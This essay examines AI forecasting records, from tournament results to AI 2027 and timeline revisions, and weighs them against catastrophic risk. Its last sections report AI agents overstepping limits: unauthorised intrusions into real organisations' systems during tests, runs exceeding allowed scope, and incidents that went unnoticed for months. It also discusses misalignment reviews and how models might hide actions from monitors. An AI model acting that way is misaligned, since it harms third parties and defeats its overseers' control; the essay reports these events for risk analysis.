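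Participants worked through four stages. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers wanted them to make accurate forecasts and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They did not want to reward persuasive arguments for wrong answers. But for questions about the year 2100, they had to award prizes before the outcomes were known.

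The median expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Months of discussion barely changed either figure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups were supposed to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill until they agreed, but they did not reach agreement.

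This disagreement is large, but it may not determine whether a donor funds AI safety. To match the malaria charities, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to eliminate about 1/1,000 of the risk the experts estimate, or 1/130 of the risk the superforecasters estimate. A donor who thinks the money would be very effective could fund AI safety on either estimate.

The two groups failed to agree even though they had months to read each other's arguments and had money at stake, so missing information probably wasn't the main problem. They seem to have started with different assumptions about how often the world changes drastically, and arguments about AI didn't alter those assumptions much.

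### How the near-term answers turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. On four of them, about AI test scores and competition results, both groups had expected much less progress than occurred. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what actually happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

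| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts forecast better on all four questions. The results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than people expected and this affected every answer. The evidence is probably closer to a single result, which would favour the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1, but only if the four results were independent. The experts had also given each outcome a probability below 50%.

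People who were far more worried about AI made the same mistake. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave AI roughly an 8% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, against Yudkowsky's 16%. Christiano wrote that if AI won gold, people who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as him, since Yudkowsky had thought it twice as likely. If AI didn't, they should give Christiano only about 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky, because both had expected that result. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky came out ahead, although he too had thought it unlikely.

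The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual amount was 0.01 million.

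The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Only AI moved quickly, so this made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better record on AI may partly reflect a habit of expecting fast change in their own field.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules: that nothing would change, and that current trends would continue. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that move slowly, which makes simple rules look good. Even so, it is hard to argue from this record that either group is unusually good at forecasting.

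### Eighteen months of underestimates

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after 2025. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, included his own forecasts in the comparison.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
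| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

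Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast was further off. The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to complete it.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who expected it, and Gary Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

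Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether that would last, so he often guessed halfway between the new trend and the old one. The new trend lasted. He also misread the early stages of growth. A score that rises from 2% to 4% has doubled, just like one that rises from 10% to 20%. If someone sees only a two-point gain and expects another two points next time, their forecasts will soon be far too low.

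Company leaders' forecasts came closest. Todd estimates that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. They have a financial reason to exaggerate, but a listener who ignored them for that reason would have made worse predictions than one who added a year to their forecasts.

Berger had similarly acknowledged in his March 2026 letter that people with short timelines had been more accurate than he had. His admission matters more than most because he runs the largest funder in the field.

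The forecasters who expected little change in the economy have done better. Todd predicted in 2025 that most of the economy would carry on roughly as normal for a while, and AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions adopt new technology slowly. It also limits what a donor can learn from the table. People forecast FrontierMath scores because the scores are easy to forecast and check, but a high score on a maths test is not itself what people fear.

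### Timelines that moved both ways

The best-known forecast from people who fear AI is "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. "AI 2027" presents this as the single most likely course of events. A forecaster can think 2027 is the most likely year for an event and still think it will probably happen later, just as the most common age of death is not the age by which half of people have died.

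In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate to about 75% in July, and Todd puts it at 70–90%. The scenario predicted that the best AI would score 85% on a test of fixing real software bugs by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. By September 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $65 billion a year, well above the $38 billion predicted for the scenario's leading company at that point.

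The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the result depends partly on which comparison they use. A published graph of how fast AI would learn to handle longer coding tasks contained an error. Actual progress was 66% as fast as the mistaken curve predicted and 104% as fast as a corrected curve predicted.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave two of the three highest estimates of the risk among Carlsmith's reviewers. Their group, the AI Futures Project, lengthened its timelines during 2025. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. They use the term for an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. By April they had moved their medians to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI had got better at coding faster than they expected (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead,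 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates were only slightly earlier and that better methods had left them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their biggest change yet in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. A company with such an AI would rather keep it and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human team without it. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

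Lifland and colleagues changed their minds most in response to an estimate from METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

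METR was very uncertain about the headline figure and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. One way to get 1.7 is to raise 2 to the power of 0.8. Starting from 1.3 instead gives only about 1.2, and starting from 3 gives 2.4. At the low end, there would be little reason to move a date by years.

Outsiders can't check which is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways.

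In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. If Sentinel too relied heavily on METR's assessment, the two revisions should count as one piece of evidence. Early in the year, 80,000 Hours had moved its own expected date later, to the early 2030s.

Forecasters who revise their dates in both directions are at least responding to something, and the AI Futures Project explains its changes more fully than almost anyone else. But the changes are worryingly large. In ten months, Lifland went from expecting an automated coder in 2032 to expecting a more capable system in 2027. A donor who planned around either date was relying on a forecast that could move by five years before the grant was spent.

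### Forecasts that came too early

Plenty of people have also expected too much. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks famous predictions about AI, had settled five of its 12 by August 2026 and marked four as wrong:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
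- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025

The one prediction that came true was the Olympiad gold medal. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme, so a success rate of one in five is probably a poor guide to AI forecasting in general.

Musk's prediction was about what AI could do, while the other three were largely about how soon hospitals, companies and programmers would hand work over to it. Forecasters seem to have expected AI's abilities to arrive later than they did and its adoption to happen sooner, which is awkward for both sides. Hinton's miss is particularly relevant because defenders of AI safety often quote his estimates of the extinction risk.

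Todd's median forecast was for the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. He thinks this may have been too optimistic, though the result could still fall within the range he gave. The community's older predictions are harder to score because few of the early warnings came with both a date and a probability. One LessWrong post from May 2022 is titled "Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records".

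Some sceptics have made dated or nearly dated forecasts. In a December 2025 post, Yarrow Bouchard expected an AI bubble to burst. Eleven months later, Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The bubble may still burst, since investors can overpay for years before prices fall. But a crash wouldn't show that the technology had stalled, since railway building continued after railway shares collapsed in the 1840s.

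Several bigger tests will come in 2030. One tournament question was whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Both groups will have been badly wrong if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027. But if AI research still requires human researchers in 2030, the people who shortened their timelines in November will have made the larger mistake.

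Most of the community's forecast dates scored since 2022 were too late, with "AI 2027" the main exception. Fear should make forecasts too early, so the record so far doesn't favour the idea that fear drives them.

### What the record implies about catastrophe

People with short timelines have been right about the speed of AI progress more often than their critics, but that doesn't establish that they are right about the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute tested more generally whether accuracy is related to views on long-term risk. It sorted the tournament's participants into four groups, from least to most accurate on the 38 settled questions. The groups' estimates of long-term risk didn't differ in any consistent way, and the correlations were all close to zero.

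Given these results, neither superforecasters nor experts can cite their general record as a reason to believe their estimates of 0.38% and 3%, respectively. The results also give some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier argument that skill at ordinary questions doesn't carry over to unprecedented ones.

A more specific argument is that the superforecasters thought extinction unlikely because they thought powerful AI was far off. They were wrong about the speed of AI progress, so perhaps they should raise their estimates of the risk. For timing alone to explain the gap between their 0.38% and the experts' 3%, the superforecasters would have to give sufficiently powerful AI only about a 13% chance of arriving by 2100, assuming the experts were certain it would.

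That seems much too low. The 21 superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave dangerous AI by 2070 a higher probability than his own 65%. They were less worried than he was mainly because they doubted that serious failures would grow until humanity permanently lost power. They were a different group answering different questions, but the main disagreement seems to be about what people would do once things started going wrong, and test scores provide almost no evidence about that.

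Rapid progress matters to someone who mainly doubted that such AI would ever arrive. It also leaves less time to make the technology safe. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, who had put the chance of the Olympiad gold medal at 8%, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term".

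Lifland and colleagues discuss both the speed of AI progress and its danger in a single post. They support their date with several extrapolations, most of which give a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They also write that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher share human aims, and that using a flawed one to build its successors would be extremely bad. This claim about danger needs a separate argument, and it could be wrong even if their date is right.

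Reviews of the AI companies' own safety claims provide the most direct link between ability and danger. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of its models covering February to July. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the assessment raised the risk rating for harmful behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse.

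Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the first of those ratings for METR. Their best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document, and the company could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

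If models are safe mainly because they are weak, each advance in capability makes them less safe. That is a good reason to take capability forecasts seriously, whatever probability one assigns to extinction. A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Neither review estimates what happens once models are no longer weak.

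### Agents that left their test environments

In 2026 AI agents also did real harm that nobody had asked for. The most prominent case was a multi-day attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Painter (2026) discussed it that September in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, at a hearing titled "Rogue AI".

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other incidents, in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left them connected. A model that attacks a real company because it believes the company is simulated is quite different from an AI trying to escape, although the company suffers the same attack.

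The case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August is harder to blame on a wrong setting, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. It asked the model to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond what the test allowed in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The usual safeguards against hacking were off, so that rate is not a good estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary tasks.

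This closely resembles one part of the argument for AI risk. The model pursued a goal that people had given it, but by means they hadn't approved. It didn't need to be hostile to do so. As of 2026, sceptics can no longer correctly say that such behaviour happens only in artificial experiments.

The incidents can also go undetected for months. One of Anthropic's four happened in January, and the company discovered it in August, after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious, which suggests that such incidents are rare, at least in Anthropic's tests. The result is less reassuring about a model that hides what it is doing, because Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million records flagged by the first stage of this larger search.

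Forecasting extinction is a much larger claim. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, and these incidents caused far less. His fifth requires failures to spread until people can't regain control. For that to happen, an agent would have to keep operating while companies and governments tried to stop it, and breaking into a system during a test is weak evidence that it could.

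People have begun to respond. The UK institute no longer turns on internet access by default in these tests, and Anthropic has given METR records to examine. Carlsmith expected small failures to prompt corrections like these, which is one reason he didn't put the chance of disaster higher. Bensinger's comparison with the general applies here too, because an army is easy to stop while it is small, and METR judged the models that people corrected in 2026 still too weak to cause a catastrophe.
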